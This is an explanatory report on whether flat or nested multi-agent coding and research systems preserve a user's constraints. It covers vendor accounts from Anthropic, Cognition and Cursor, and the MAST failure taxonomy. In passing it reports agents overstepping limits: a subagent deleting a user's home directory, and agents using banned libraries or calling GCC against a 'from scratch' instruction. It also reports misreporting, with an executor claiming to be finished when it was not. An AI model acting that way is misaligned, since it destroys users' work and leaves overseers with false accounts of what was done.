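# Flat and deeply nested multi-agent AI systems: what the evidence says about keeping the user's intent

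## What flat and nested agent systems are, and what it means to keep the user's intent

A multi-agent AI system is a group of programs, each running on a large language model, that share one task. In some of these systems, one coordinator hands out all the work to helpers. In others, the helpers can start helpers of their own, and programs rewrite the user's request several times before any of them acts on it. Commercial coding assistants now offer both designs, and developers have argued in public since 2025 about whether the extra layers do more good than harm. They argue about speed and cost, and also about whether the finished work is still what the user asked for, which is harder to measure.

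The basic unit is the agent. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), a post by the developer of the Claude models, defines agents as language models that use tools autonomously in a loop. A tool is anything the model can call: a web search, a command line, a file editor. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the loop out. The agent keeps a history h. At step t the model reads the history and picks an action α, the environment returns an observation o, and the pair goes onto the end:

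h_{t+1} = h_t ⊕ (α_t, o_t)

The history begins with the task and grows with every step until it fills the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can read at once. The system then cuts some of the text or replaces it with a summary.

### One request, three systems

Suppose a user types, "Move our billing service to the new database, do not change the public interface, keep customer data in the EU." The user also doesn't want anything deleted, but leaves that out because no competent colleague would need to be told.

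A single agent given this task reads the code, writes a migration script, copies the tables and runs the tests, all in one history. The user's sentence stays at the top of that history, so the words "in the EU" are in the text the model is reading when it chooses a region for the new database.

That works as long as the job fits in the agent's context window. A billing migration may involve hundreds of files. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* explains that every file read and every half-finished thought stays in the window, which slows responses and raises the cost. If the system then summarises the history to make room, the EU clause can disappear even with only one agent. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which this kind of compression dropped side constraints. A single agent has no handoffs in which to lose instructions, but it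 can still lose them when its history is summarised.

The second system has an orchestrator, an agent that divides the task, hands parts to other agents and combines their results. It starts four subagents. One rewrites the service's queries, one converts the database schema, one copies the customer data and one runs the tests. The orchestrator writes each subagent a brief that describes its share of the job. The brief for the copying might read: "Copy all customer tables from the old billing database to the new one. Verify row counts. Report any mismatch." This brief is sensible, but it does not mention the EU.

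Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, works much like this. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Create custom subagents*, a subagent starts with a fresh context window, without the conversation so far, and works from a delegation message that the main agent writes. Most subagents also load the project's standing instruction files. The copying subagent would therefore receive an EU rule that the team had written into those files, but it would receive a rule that the user typed into the chat only if the main agent included it in the delegation message. The exception is a "fork", a subagent that inherits the whole conversation.

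In the third system, the copying subagent finds its share of the work too large and starts separate subagents to copy the customer tables, copy the archived invoices and set up nightly backups. The user's request now passes through two briefs before it reaches the agent that picks a storage region for the backups. Suppose that this time the orchestrator told the copying subagent to create the database in an EU region. The copying subagent may still ask the backup agent only for nightly backups of the new database. The live data then sits in Frankfurt and the backups go to Virginia, although every agent followed its brief.

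Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes a nested system built at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. A root planner is responsible for the user's whole instruction and spawns subplanners for narrower slices of it, which can spawn subplanners of their own. The workers at the bottom have no view of the larger system and exchange no messages with one another. Each worker delivers one written handoff to the planner that requested its task. Lin's team ran such a system for a week to build a web browser, and it peaked at roughly 1,000 code commits an hour.

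To find where the EU rule was lost, an investigator needs the trace, the full record of messages, reasoning, tool calls and results. Lin's team logged all of the agents' messages, actions and command outputs with timestamps so that it could replay a session. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of whether a user's limits survive delegation, uses a smaller trace that lists only tool calls and handoffs. In the billing case, the tool calls would show the backups going to Virginia, and the handoffs would show which brief left out the region.

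### Depth, width and the word "flat"

Delegation depth is the number of handoffs between the agent the user addresses and the agent that does the work. The three systems above have depths of 0, 1 and 2. Width is the number of subagents one agent directs. The orchestrator in the example has a width of four.

Vendors count depth the same way but set different limits on it. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the root session is at depth 0 and the default limit is 1, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*. The page advises users to keep that default unless they specifically need recursive delegation, because a higher limit can turn one broad instruction into repeated rounds of spawning agents. Codex also limits open agent threads to six at a time by default. Anthropic lets Claude Code go five levels below the main conversation, and users cannot change that limit.

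Adding layers to an agent system usually adds agents too. If every agent above the bottom layer directs four others, the system has four workers at depth 1, sixteen at depth 2 and sixty-four at depth 3. An experiment that compares shallow and deep trees built this way also varies the number of agents and the number of briefs.

A nested architecture is a system of depth 2 or more. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) makes the same distinction, separating one orchestrator with a pool of subagents from a hierarchy in which agents at level k can spawn agents at level k+1. The benchmark *MS-Eval* (2026) does not test nested systems, because it gives delegation tools only to the main agent.

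"Flat" is more ambiguous, because the literature uses it in three ways. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), the "flat" condition is one model acting step by step, and an orchestrator with workers counts as hierarchical. *From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (2026) calls an orchestrator with one layer of workers flat, and contrasts it with several layers of management. In the survey *Beyond Self-Talk* (2025), a flat architecture has no orchestrator, and agents of equal standing talk to one another without central oversight. Kim and colleagues also use "flat" to mean that there is no orchestrator.

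This confusion can lead readers to misinterpret evidence. Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, reports that a "flat structure" failed at Cursor. Twenty agents that coordinated through a shared file slowed to the throughput of two or three, and with no hierarchy they avoided the hard tasks. This is evidence against a team of equals, but not for deep nesting, because it leaves open whether one orchestrator with a single layer of workers would have done just as well.

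From here on, "flat" means a system of depth 0 or 1, and a "peer team" is a group of equals without an orchestrator. "Flat" has a similar meaning in management research. As *OrgAgent* (2026) summarises that research, a flat organisation has shorter communication paths and fewer layers of supervision, but weaker control over complex work.

### What counts as keeping the intent

Intent fidelity is how far the final result serves the user's goal and respects the user's constraints, stated and implied. In the billing request, the stated goal is to move the service. The unchanged interface and the EU rule are stated constraints, and the wish that nothing gets deleted is an implied one.

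Xu and colleagues make the stated part precise by treating a request as a pair u = (g, B), where g is the goal and B is the boundary, meaning everything the user has withheld. B contains the actions reserved for the user's approval, the sensitive items with the audiences allowed to see them, and one critical constraint in plain language. In one of their tasks, the user wants the agent to check pending vendor payments and draft a payment batch, but issue nothing before approval. The tool that issues payments is available alongside the tools that prepare them, so an agent can finish the required work and then issue the payments without approval, even with no attacker involved.

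Implied constraints are harder to score this way because someone has to write them down first. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that rebooks an employee's travel after a meeting moves. The full request, which hardly anyone would type out, includes arrival before the meeting starts, the same cabin class unless someone approves a change, an instruction to ask if the meeting time is missing, and permission to act alone only on domestic trips with a fare difference of at most 200.

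Lin's browser project had the same problem. The team assumed that agents would keep the software reasonably fast, but they did so only after the team added explicit instructions and enforced timeouts. Lin blames the original instructions, not the system around the agents. This matters when judging depth, because a handoff cannot drop a requirement that the user never wrote, though a long chain might leave the last agent with less context from which to infer it.

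Intent fidelity concerns the user's intent. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) uses a similar term, "intent preservation", for behaviour that stays consistent with the purposes of the organisation, the role and the developer behind a deployed agent. It explicitly excludes the user's own request from that trusted set. An agent could therefore fully satisfy this definition while refusing the billing migration because it is against company policy.

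Suppose the migration finishes and the test suite passes. Row counts match, every public endpoint returns what it returned before, and the invoices add up, but the new database is in Virginia instead of Frankfurt. A benchmark that scores the run by its tests will record a success, because the tests check what the billing service does, and it does the same thing in either location. Task success is therefore an imperfect stand-in for fidelity. In practice, too, passing automated checks may not be enough. When Cursor's agents moved part of the company's code to a different interface framework, the result passed those checks, but Lin wrote that it still needed careful review.

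Constraint retention, the share of the original constraints that the final work still respects, measures part of the gap. The Virginia run keeps the interface and deletes nothing, so it retains two of the three constraints, yet it gets full marks for task success. The measure is crude because it gives a breach of data-protection law the same weight as any other broken constraint, but it can detect violations that the tests miss.

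The copying subagent might never have received the EU rule and still have chosen Dublin, because Dublin was the default. Xu and colleagues call this a "near miss", meaning that the constraint was weakened or absent for the acting agent but no violation happened to follow. A study that looks only at results will miss these cases. A system can also avoid violations by doing nothing. To avoid counting that as safety, Chen and colleagues count the decisions that break a requirement separately from those that satisfy all of them.

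### Why anyone delegates, and what a brief leaves out

Even if each handoff is a risk, people have good reasons to delegate. Subagents keep bulky side work out of the main context window. For example, a test run may produce thousands of lines of log when the orchestrator needs only three. Subagents can also work in parallel. Anthropic reports that running three to five subagents at once, each making several tool calls at once, cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries.

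Specialisation is another reason, and it can directly enforce the user's constraints. A subagent with read-only access to the old billing database cannot delete anything from it, even if instructed to. A subagent that has not spent two hours on one approach can also judge it afresh. Anthropic gives the example of a reviewing subagent that starts a separate verifier for each problem it finds. This use of depth 2 is unrelated to the size of the job.

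A single agent has the whole history available at every step, while a team must compress that history into messages when agents hand off work. Kim and colleagues call this a "coordination tax". Anthropic's lead agent at first compressed too much, writing short briefs such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the car-chip crisis of 2021, and two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. Anthropic concluded that a brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. These are sound rules for dividing labour, but an orchestrator could follow all four and still leave out the EU, because the task boundaries separate one subagent's work from the next and don't cover the limits the user set.

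Chen and colleagues list the ways a requirement can be lost without an attacker: the orchestrator leaves it out of a summary, a relay shortens it, or the agent that merges the results never checks them against it. A requirement can also be partly lost, so Xu and colleagues classify a constraint after each handoff as preserved, weakened or absent. For example, "keep customer data in the EU" might become "prefer EU regions" before it disappears.

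Information is also lost on the way back up. A subagent returns a summary, and in a nested Claude Code run only the top-level subagent's summary reaches the main conversation. An orchestrator that still has the EU rule in its context may receive "backups configured, all checks passed" and have no reason to check where the backups are stored.

A subagent can cause harm for reasons other than losing the user's intent as work is handed between agents. Xu and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which a user asked Codex to clean up one project directory and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. The request clearly implied that files outside the project should be left alone. But according to Xu and colleagues, OpenAI traced the damage to an agent running with full access to the file system. That is a permissions problem, and a single agent with the same access could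 have done the same thing.

Delegation may also help preserve the user's intent, because a short brief that includes the EU rule may keep it more prominent than a history of 150,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text) with the rule at the very top. Describing the mechanism cannot settle whether delegation loses more than it protects, or whether the losses compound as the chain grows.

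### The question in testable form

With the model, task and compute fixed, does reducing the depth of delegation raise constraint retention, and how much does it lower task success? Let R(d) be the share of constraints retained at depth d, and S(d) the share of tasks completed. If shorter chains retain more constraints, R(1) should be higher than R(2). The resulting loss in task success is S(2) − S(1), which could be zero, or negative if the extra layer only hinders the work.

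A comparison of flat and nested systems should hold the model, the task and the compute fixed, because each can affect the result. Deep systems often use cheaper models at the bottom layer, and a weak model may ignore a constraint even when it arrives intact. Some tasks are easier to divide among agents than others. Compute matters most, because multi-agent systems use much more of it and may do better for that reason. Anthropic found that its agents used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many.

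Few studies hold all of this constant and measure both quantities. Kim and colleagues match the computational budget by giving a single agent more rounds of reasoning to make up for a team's parallel work. But their main outcome is task success, and none of their architectures has more than one orchestrator, so their study provides some evidence about S(0) and S(1) but very little about R. Xu and colleagues score completion and violations separately and vary the depth from one level to three. But the number of workers in their trees doubles with each level, from two to eight, and they warn against attributing the effects to depth alone.

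## What developers reported: the debate of 2025 and how it moved in 2026

Developers could not wait for controlled comparisons before choosing an architecture, and in June 2025 two companies published their reasoning. On 12 June, Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, advised against building multi-agent systems. The next day, Anthropic explained how it had built one for Claude's Research feature. The two accounts have a good deal in common despite their apparent disagreement, and both companies have since changed what they build.

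### Cognition's argument for a single agent

Yan (2025), in *Don’t Build Multi-Agents*, starts from a common design, an orchestrator with one layer of subagents. In his example, a user asks for a clone of Flappy Bird. The orchestrator asks one subagent for a moving background with green pipes and hit boxes, and another for a bird that the player can move up and down. The first subagent misreads its assignment and builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second builds a bird that doesn't look like a game asset and moves nothing like the one in Flappy Bird. The last agent has to combine these two parts into a game.

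Yan doubts that copying the user's original request into both briefs would be enough, because in a real product the request is rarely a single message. The user has usually gone back and forth with the agent, the agent has probably called tools before deciding how to split the work, and any detail from that history can change how a subagent should read its task. If the user mentioned in a later message that the game was for small children, the original request won't contain it. Yan therefore tells developers to share full agent traces, not just individual messages.

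If both subagents receive the full trace, the background will no longer look like Mario, but the bird and the background may still come out in completely different visual styles, because the subagents work at the same time and can't see each other's work. Nobody specified a style, so each subagent picked one. Yan's principle is that actions carry implicit decisions, and that conflicting decisions lead to bad results.

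The Mario background is a loss of intent, because the user asked for one game and a subagent built part of another. The clash of styles is different, because each subagent may have followed everything the user said. It also arises between two subagents of the same orchestrator, so reducing a nested system to one orchestrator and its workers would not fix it.

Yan therefore defaults to a system of depth 0, in which a single agent does everything in one continuous context. For tasks too long to fit, he adds a second model used only to compress the history into key details, events and decisions. He warns that this is hard to get right and says Cognition has fine-tuned a smaller model for it. The compression can drop a constraint just as a brief can, but all later actions then rest on the same compressed history, whereas parallel subagents would each work from a different brief.

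Yan gives no measurements and concedes that the Flappy Bird story may seem contrived, but he also describes a real case, "edit apply models". In 2024 many large models were bad at producing correctly formatted code edits, so developers had the large model explain the change in prose and a small model rewrite the file from that explanation. The small model often misread slight ambiguities in the explanation and made the wrong edit. By mid-2025 a single model more often decided on the edit and applied it in one action, which removed the handoff and the errors it caused. This is weak evidence about handoffs in general, because the receiving model was small and large models had presumably become better at editing in the meantime.

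### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's system has depth 1. A lead agent reads the user's query, plans the research and starts subagents that search in parallel, each in its own context window. It then reads their findings and decides whether to start more. A separate agent adds the citations at the end. The lead agent saves its plan to external memory because the system truncates its context beyond 200,000 tokens, which could remove the plan.

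On an internal research evaluation, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 leading a group of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One query asked for all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system found the answers by dividing the companies among subagents, while the single agent failed with slow, sequential searches. Anthropic gives only the relative gain, so the two scores could be 10% and 19%, or 50% and 95%, which would matter a great deal to someone choosing an architecture.

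The team also used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent, going by Anthropic's typical token counts for each kind of system. In Anthropic's analysis of BrowseComp, a test of whether browsing agents can locate hard-to-find information, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem.

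That leaves open how much of the 90.2% gain comes from having several agents. A single agent with four times the token budget might have closed much of the gap, and compute-matched experiments test this possibility. But a single agent can't just read four times as much, because its context window fills up, and Anthropic's argument for subagents is based on each having its own window. Adding tokens also wasn't always the best way to improve results, since upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 brought a larger gain than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget.

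Anthropic reported that, early on, vague briefs sent several subagents after the same material, and the lead agent sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query. In response, Anthropic added rules of thumb to the prompt, such as using one agent with three to ten tool calls for a simple fact, and more than ten subagents only for complex research. When the post appeared, the lead agent still waited for each group of subagents to finish and could not steer them in the meantime, so a subagent that had misunderstood its brief would carry on to the end.

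Anthropic graded the research outputs using a language model and a rubric that covered factual accuracy, citation accuracy, completeness, source quality and efficient use of tools. Completeness, meaning whether the answer covers everything requested, is the criterion closest to the user's intent. None of the criteria is about limits the user has set. The automated evaluation missed early agents' preference for search-optimised content farms over lower-ranked academic PDFs and personal blogs, but human testers noticed it. Few users would think to forbid content farms, so the wish to avoid them was implied, and the agents met it better only after Anthropic added guidance on source quality to the prompts.

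### Why reading divides more easily than writing

Anthropic considered multi-agent systems a poor fit, at the time, for tasks in which all agents need the same context or depend on one another's work. It included most coding in that group, and Cognition was writing about coding. Yan approved of how Claude Code used subagents in June 2025, when a subagent usually answered a question without writing code and never worked in parallel with the main agent.

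So both companies accepted subagents that read and were wary of subagents that write. If two subagents read the same file, the only harm is that the user pays twice. If they return conflicting answers, the orchestrator can compare them and check. Conflicting writes are harder to fix. In the billing migration, one subagent might store invoice amounts as whole cents while another writes queries that expect euros with a decimal point. Each choice is reasonable on its own, but by the time anyone notices the conflict, other code may depend on both.

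Anthropic still applies a version of this distinction in Claude Code. Its built-in Explore and Plan subagents can only read, and they start without the project's standing instruction files, which keeps them fast and cheap. Anthropic reasons that the main agent still has the rules in those files when it reads the results. This works for most rules, but it assumes that the results include the information the main agent needs to apply them. If a subagent recommends the cheapest hosting plan without saying where the servers are, the main agent still has the EU rule but will find it harder to enforce.

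### One writer, several advisers

On 22 April 2026, Yan (2026) revised his advice in *Multi-Agents*. He wrote that models had become better at using tools and at summarising their context for collaborators, and that Cognition now ran multi-agent systems that worked in practice. In most of these systems, one agent does the writing and the others advise it. He still objected to groups of agents that write in parallel, and reported that most ideas in that area still saw no meaningful adoption.

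The review loop is the most surprising of the new designs. Devin writes a pull request (a proposed set of code changes), and a separate agent, Devin Review, checks it for bugs. It finds an average of two bugs per pull request, and about 58% of them are severe, including logic errors and security vulnerabilities. Yan found that the loop works best when the two agents share no context beforehand, which is hard to reconcile with his 2025 rule that agents should share their full traces.

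Yan gives two reasons for this. First, a coding agent that has worked for hours carries a long history of files, commands and abandoned ideas, and models make worse decisions as their context grows, an effect known as context rot. The reviewer starts with only the changed code and looks up whatever else it needs. Second, the reviewer hasn't read the specification and has to reason backwards from the code, so it can question things the coding agent took for granted, including mistakes in the user's instructions, such as a request for an insecure pattern.

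The reviewer can work with so little context because it doesn't decide anything. It returns its findings to Devin, which filters them using the user's instructions. Without that filter, according to Yan, the agents may loop, do work outside the task or disobey the user. The rule about full traces therefore still applies, except to an agent that only advises the one that acts.

A reviewer without context is also unlikely to catch violations of some of the user's constraints. Code that writes backups to Virginia contains no bug, and an agent that wasn't told about the EU rule has no reason to flag it. It might also suggest removing an EU setting as unnecessary. Yan's figures measure code quality, and he doesn't report how many of the findings were false alarms or how many bugs a reviewer with the full trace would have caught.

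Cursor's experience supports the same conclusion. In a later project, its team tried reviewers that saw the worker's full transcript, only its output, or only the codebase. Lin reports in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that no single kind caught everything and that combining them worked better, again without figures for each. A reviewer with the transcript could in principle detect that the worker had departed from its brief, but it would also need the user's request to detect that the brief was wrong.

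Another of Cognition's designs does follow the old rule. A cheaper model does the work and can consult a more capable one, which Yan calls a "smart friend". Cognition found it best to give the smart friend a copy of the working model's entire context and ask a broad question like "what should I do?", because asking a narrow question requires the weaker model to already know where the difficulty lies. Results were disappointing with SWE-1.5, Cognition's own fast model, which was not good enough at judging when to ask for help. The design worked well when both models were strong.

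Cognition also offers real delegation, in which a manager Devin can split a large task, start child Devins and coordinate them. Yan lists several faults that took dedicated work to fix and that Cognition was still improving on. Managers were too prescriptive, which backfired when they had too little context about the codebase. They also wrote instructions as if their children shared their state. For example, a manager might write "use the region we agreed on" when the agreement was not in the child's context. Children did not pass on discoveries that mattered to other children unless developers specifically arranged for it.

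Over-prescription deserves attention because most worries about delegation are about managers leaving instructions out. A manager that tells a child agent exactly how to copy the billing tables adds requirements that the user never set, and the child cannot tell these apart from the user's own. If one of them conflicts with the EU rule, the child may keep the added requirement and drop the rule.

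### Cursor's route to nested planners

Yan contrasted his own work with a wave of sensational demonstrations, such as Cursor's web browser and Anthropic's C compiler, in which very many agents worked on one engineering project. He objected that such projects have a simple success criterion that a program can check, while most real software does not. The developers' accounts of these projects are still useful because they describe designs that failed as well as ones that worked.

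Willison (2026), a programmer who follows these tools closely, wrote about the browser project on 19 January 2026. Its lead, Wilson Lin, first asked a single agent for a plan and then repeatedly told it to keep going. The agent lost track of its work and declared success far too early. Lin next tried the peer team that got stuck on its shared file. He then tried a pipeline in which a planner set out the approach, an executor turned the plan into tasks for workers, and a judge decided after each round whether to run another. The two handoffs, from planner to executor and from executor to worker, gave the system a depth of 2, but it had no recursion. The pipeline solved many coordination problems but was too rigid. The slowest worker held up every round, and agents that went in a bad direction often could not correct themselves until the next round.

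Lin responded by merging the planner into the executor, and later dropped the judge. This left one orchestrator with a single layer of workers, which is the flat architecture that the January account does not discuss. The executor then slept at random, stopped running agents, did the work itself, would not plan more than a few narrow tasks and reported that it was finished when it wasn't. Lin thought it had too many jobs, since it had to plan, explore, start tasks, check on workers, review and edit code, merge the results and decide when to stop.

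Of the developers' reports, Lin's comes closest to comparing depth 1 with depth 2, and it favours depth 2 on capability. But the final design both allowed planners to start subplanners and stopped the root planner from writing code. If the executor failed because it was overloaded, taking away its coding and merging work might have been enough, without a second layer of planning. Lin does not describe a run with one planner that only plans and a single layer of workers.

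These accounts contain less about whether the agents kept to their instructions. Fortune (2026) asked whether such a system could run for days without drifting from its task, and reported that Cursor's researchers found the answer to be "mostly yes". Cursor published no measure of drift to support this, and Lin wrote that the system still needed periodic fresh starts to counter drift.

Lin told the agents that they were building a browser from scratch, but they still pulled in outside libraries for parts they could have written themselves. Lin treats this as an oversight in the instructions, and the problem was corrected in a later run that specified which libraries the agents must not use. His explanation may be right, but the same facts would also fit a loss during delegation, in which planners left "from scratch" out of the tasks they wrote but passed on a concrete list of banned libraries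 more reliably. The team could have used its logs, which contain every message, to distinguish the two explanations, but Lin does not report such an analysis.

### The SQLite experiment

Cursor published its next account on 20 July 2026, according to *Cursor Rewrites SQLite* (2026). The team gave its agents the 835-page manual for the database engine SQLite and told them to build the entire engine in the programming language Rust, without the source code, the tests or internet access. It then graded the results on millions of database queries that the agents did not know about. The team gave an old and a new version of the nested system the same models and the same amount of time.

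Lin uses this project to argue for the hypothesis that nesting protects the goal. He thinks single agents drift because they have to work through every detail of a large task while holding the overall aim in context. Fully separating planning from implementation would keep the planner's context free for the aim and let each worker devote its context to one narrow piece. Even if this is correct, it explains how the planner keeps track of what the user wanted, but the workers still depend on what the planner passes on.

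After four hours, the new system passed 73% to 85% of the queries, depending on the models, and the old one passed 11% to 77%. Every configuration of the new system later reached 100%. Both systems were nested, so nesting can't explain the difference. It came from new coordination rules and tools, and one of the rules is close to Yan's point about implicit decisions. In the old system, two planners unaware of each other would build the same concept in different ways. The new one requires planners to make design decisions themselves and to ensure that no two branches of the tree decide the same question.

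In the runs with the model Grok 4.5, the old system made 68,000 commits in two hours, about 70 times the new system's pace, but most of that activity was wasted. It had more than 70,000 merge conflicts before the team paused it, and it had split the database into 54 packages, three of them for SQL. The new system had fewer than a thousand conflicts in four hours and ended with nine packages.

Much of this would not have shown up in test scores alone. When Fable 5 planned and Composer 2.5 did the work, the new system's engine came to 9,908 lines of code and the old system's to 64,305, yet both eventually passed every test. A user who has to maintain the database would care about that difference, although nobody had listed compact code as a requirement.

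The comparison that would matter most for depth is missing. Lin ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 "on their own", which could mean a single agent or a swarm with the same model in every role. He graded those runs only informally and drew no conclusions about their quality. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* puts the cost at $5,153 for Opus 4.8 alone and $1,339 for the system in which Opus planned and Composer did the work. That saving can't be attributed to the architecture, because Composer is a much cheaper model and handled most of the tokens.

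Lin compares the system to a compiler, which translates source code into machine code. Planners translate the user's goal into tasks, and then into smaller tasks until a worker can carry them out. He adds that a compiler preserves meaning at every step, whereas the swarm is "probabilistic at every one", and he describes the new rules as an attempt to close that gap. Lin is a developer of one of the deepest systems in use, and here he openly acknowledges the case against long chains.

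### A compiler from sixteen equal agents

The other project that Yan named had no orchestrator. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes sixteen agents that shared one code repository. Each session began with the same prompt, which Carlini had written, and the agent chose its own task. It claimed the task by creating a text file named after it. If another agent had already claimed that task, the version control system forced the second agent to choose a different one. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the team wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux kernel for three types of processor. The project cost just under $20,000.

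Cursor's peer team had also used locks, but failed. Carlini's agents had a separate lock for each task, while Cursor's had queued for one shared file, and they also ran on a different model. The tests may have mattered more than either difference. While hundreds of independent tests were failing, each agent could pick a different one, so the work was divided without an orchestrator. When the agents moved on to the Linux kernel, which is one giant task, they all hit the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini got them working in parallel again by using GCC, an existing compiler, for most of the kernel's files, so that each agent could look for faults in a different set of the remaining files.

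Carlini stresses that the tests have to be nearly perfect, because otherwise the agents will solve the wrong problem. In effect, he wrote down his intent in the tests. The outcome also shows that handoffs don't explain every departure from the user's intent. He had asked for a compiler written from scratch with no dependencies, and every agent received that request directly. Yet the agents could not make their own output small enough for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, so the finished compiler calls GCC for that stage, which Carlini describes as cheating.

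Willison reports that Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler framework, later reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Outside reviews like this are unusual for these projects. Carlini was uneasy about the precedent. He writes that it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done, when it rarely is.

### How much weight these reports can bear

These reports come from people who build and run the systems, so they have a realism that laboratory tasks often lack. But the companies behind them have a commercial interest. Cognition sells Devin, Anthropic charges for tokens, and Cursor's cheapest SQLite run relied on Cursor's own worker model. The most credible parts are therefore those that don't help sales. Anthropic called most coding a poor fit for the architecture it was presenting, Yan admitted that his company's own model was too weak for one of his designs, and Lin described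 several failed systems in detail.

Headline figures deserve more caution. Anthropic's 90.2% comes from an evaluation that outsiders can't rerun. Cursor gave both versions of its system equal time, but not equal tokens or spending. It also left out GPT-5.6 Sol, which had gone into runaway spirals, because there was no time to adapt the prompts to it. Lin discloses this, but it means the published results cover models that worked well with the system.

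The companies counted correct answers, bugs and passed tests, but none measured how many of a user's constraints survived. Their evidence about intent is limited to anecdotes like the unwanted libraries. The largest projects are also far from ordinary use. The Decoder cites a study from late 2025 in which 68% of agents in production completed at most ten steps before a human intervened. A person who checks that often has a chance to catch a dropped requirement, but Cursor's browser agents ran for a week without intervention.

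### How deep current products nest

Anthropic changed its approach to nesting several times in 2026. In June, version 2.1.172 of Claude Code let subagents start their own subagents for the first time, and Anthropic (2026) capped the chains at five levels to keep agents from multiplying out of control. Version 2.1.217, released on 21 July, added settings for the depth of nesting and the number of simultaneous subagents (Tech Dev Notes, *Claude Code 2.1.217*, 2026) and turned nesting off by default (Classmethod, *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates*, 2026).

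The default has since gone up again, to three layers of subagents below the main conversation, according to Anthropic's current documentation. Users can change that number, so the fixed limit of five levels no longer applies. A subagent at the limit loses the tool for starting others and does the remaining work itself. By default, Claude can't start another subagent while twenty are running.

Codex's default of one layer is stricter. In Devin, a manager can start child agents, and Yan describes only that one layer without naming a maximum. He thinks the practical arrangement is for a manager to split the work, child agents to carry it out and the manager to combine the results. He considers networks of agents that negotiate freely with one another mostly a distraction.

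Anthropic and OpenAI both say their limits are meant to prevent runaway spawning, which is a problem of cost and control. Limits chosen for that purpose may be looser or stricter than needed to keep the user's constraints intact.

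## What execution records show: taxonomies of multi-agent failure

Cursor's logs could have shown where the words "from scratch" got lost, but the company published no such analysis. Academic researchers have analyzed other systems this way by collecting traces, reading them for mistakes, sorting the mistakes into types and counting each type. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST, and later researchers compare their own taxonomies with it.

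One of MAST's three categories is inter-agent misalignment, in which agents misread, ignore or fail to inform one another. *Global Coherence* (2026), a theoretical paper on agent teams, notes that failure taxonomies list it among the most common failures. The counts for individual types of failure are much weaker evidence than the category total that these systems fail mainly because information gets lost between agents. If that is the main cause, there is a strong argument for shorter chains.

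### How Cemri and colleagues built MAST

The team started without a list of errors. Using a method social scientists call grounded theory, its annotators read about 150 traces from five systems, noted what went wrong, and merged and split their notes until they found nothing new in further traces. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines each. A run counted as a failure if the system did not achieve the task's intended objectives.

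The five systems differ in structure. ChatDev and MetaGPT imitate software companies, with agents in roles such as chief executive, programmer and reviewer. HyperAgent has a central planner that directs agents that find, edit and run code. In AppWorld, a supervisor directs agents that each operate one app, such as Gmail or Spotify. AG2 is a general framework for building agent teams, and the researchers used it to have agents solve maths problems through conversation.

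Three annotators then tested whether separate readers would apply the definitions in the same way. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of judgements on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa corrects for chance because two annotators who never mark a rare failure will agree about it nearly all the time. On the first five traces, kappa was only 0.24. The annotators rewrote the definitions together, then reached 0.92 on five new traces and 0.84 on five more. The published value of 0.88 is the average of those last two rounds, so it comes from ten traces read by people who had spent hours settling their disagreements. The annotators later reached 0.79 on two systems they had not used before, OpenManus and Magentic-One, without changing the definitions again.

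To annotate a larger collection of traces, the researchers gave the definitions and some worked examples to o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI. Its agreement with the experts had a kappa of 0.77. It found 77% of the failures the experts had marked, and 83% of the failures it reported were ones they had also marked. In the third version of the paper, the researchers used this annotator on 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. About 83% of those traces come from ChatDev, MetaGPT and AG2, so systems in which a planner or supervisor hands work to specialised agents, as in today's coding assistants, are only a small part of the data.

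### The fourteen failure modes

The table gives the shares from the third version. Each one is a percentage of all the failures that the annotator marked.

| Failure mode | Definition | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **System design issues** | | **44.2%** |
| Disobey task specification | The system breaks a stated requirement or constraint of the task | 11.8% |
| Disobey role specification | An agent goes outside its assigned role and acts like another agent | 1.5% |
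| Step repetition | Agents needlessly repeat steps they have already completed | 15.7% |
| Loss of conversation history | Recent context disappears and the agent returns to an earlier state | 2.8% |
| Unaware of termination conditions | Agents do not recognise that they should stop | 12.4% |
| **Inter-agent misalignment** | | **32.35%** |
| Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts without reason and may lose its context | 2.2% |
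| Fail to ask for clarification | An agent proceeds on unclear or incomplete information without asking | 6.8% |
| Task derailment | Agents move away from the intended objective | 7.4% |
| Information withholding | An agent has important information and does not share it | 0.85% |
| Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards what another agent has told it | 1.9% |
| Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent's action does not follow from its own reasoning | 13.2% |
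| **Task verification** | | **23.5%** |
| Premature termination | Agents stop before they have met the objective | 6.2% |
| No or incomplete verification | Agents skip all or part of the checking | 8.2% |
| Incorrect verification | Agents check the work but do so wrongly | 9.1% |

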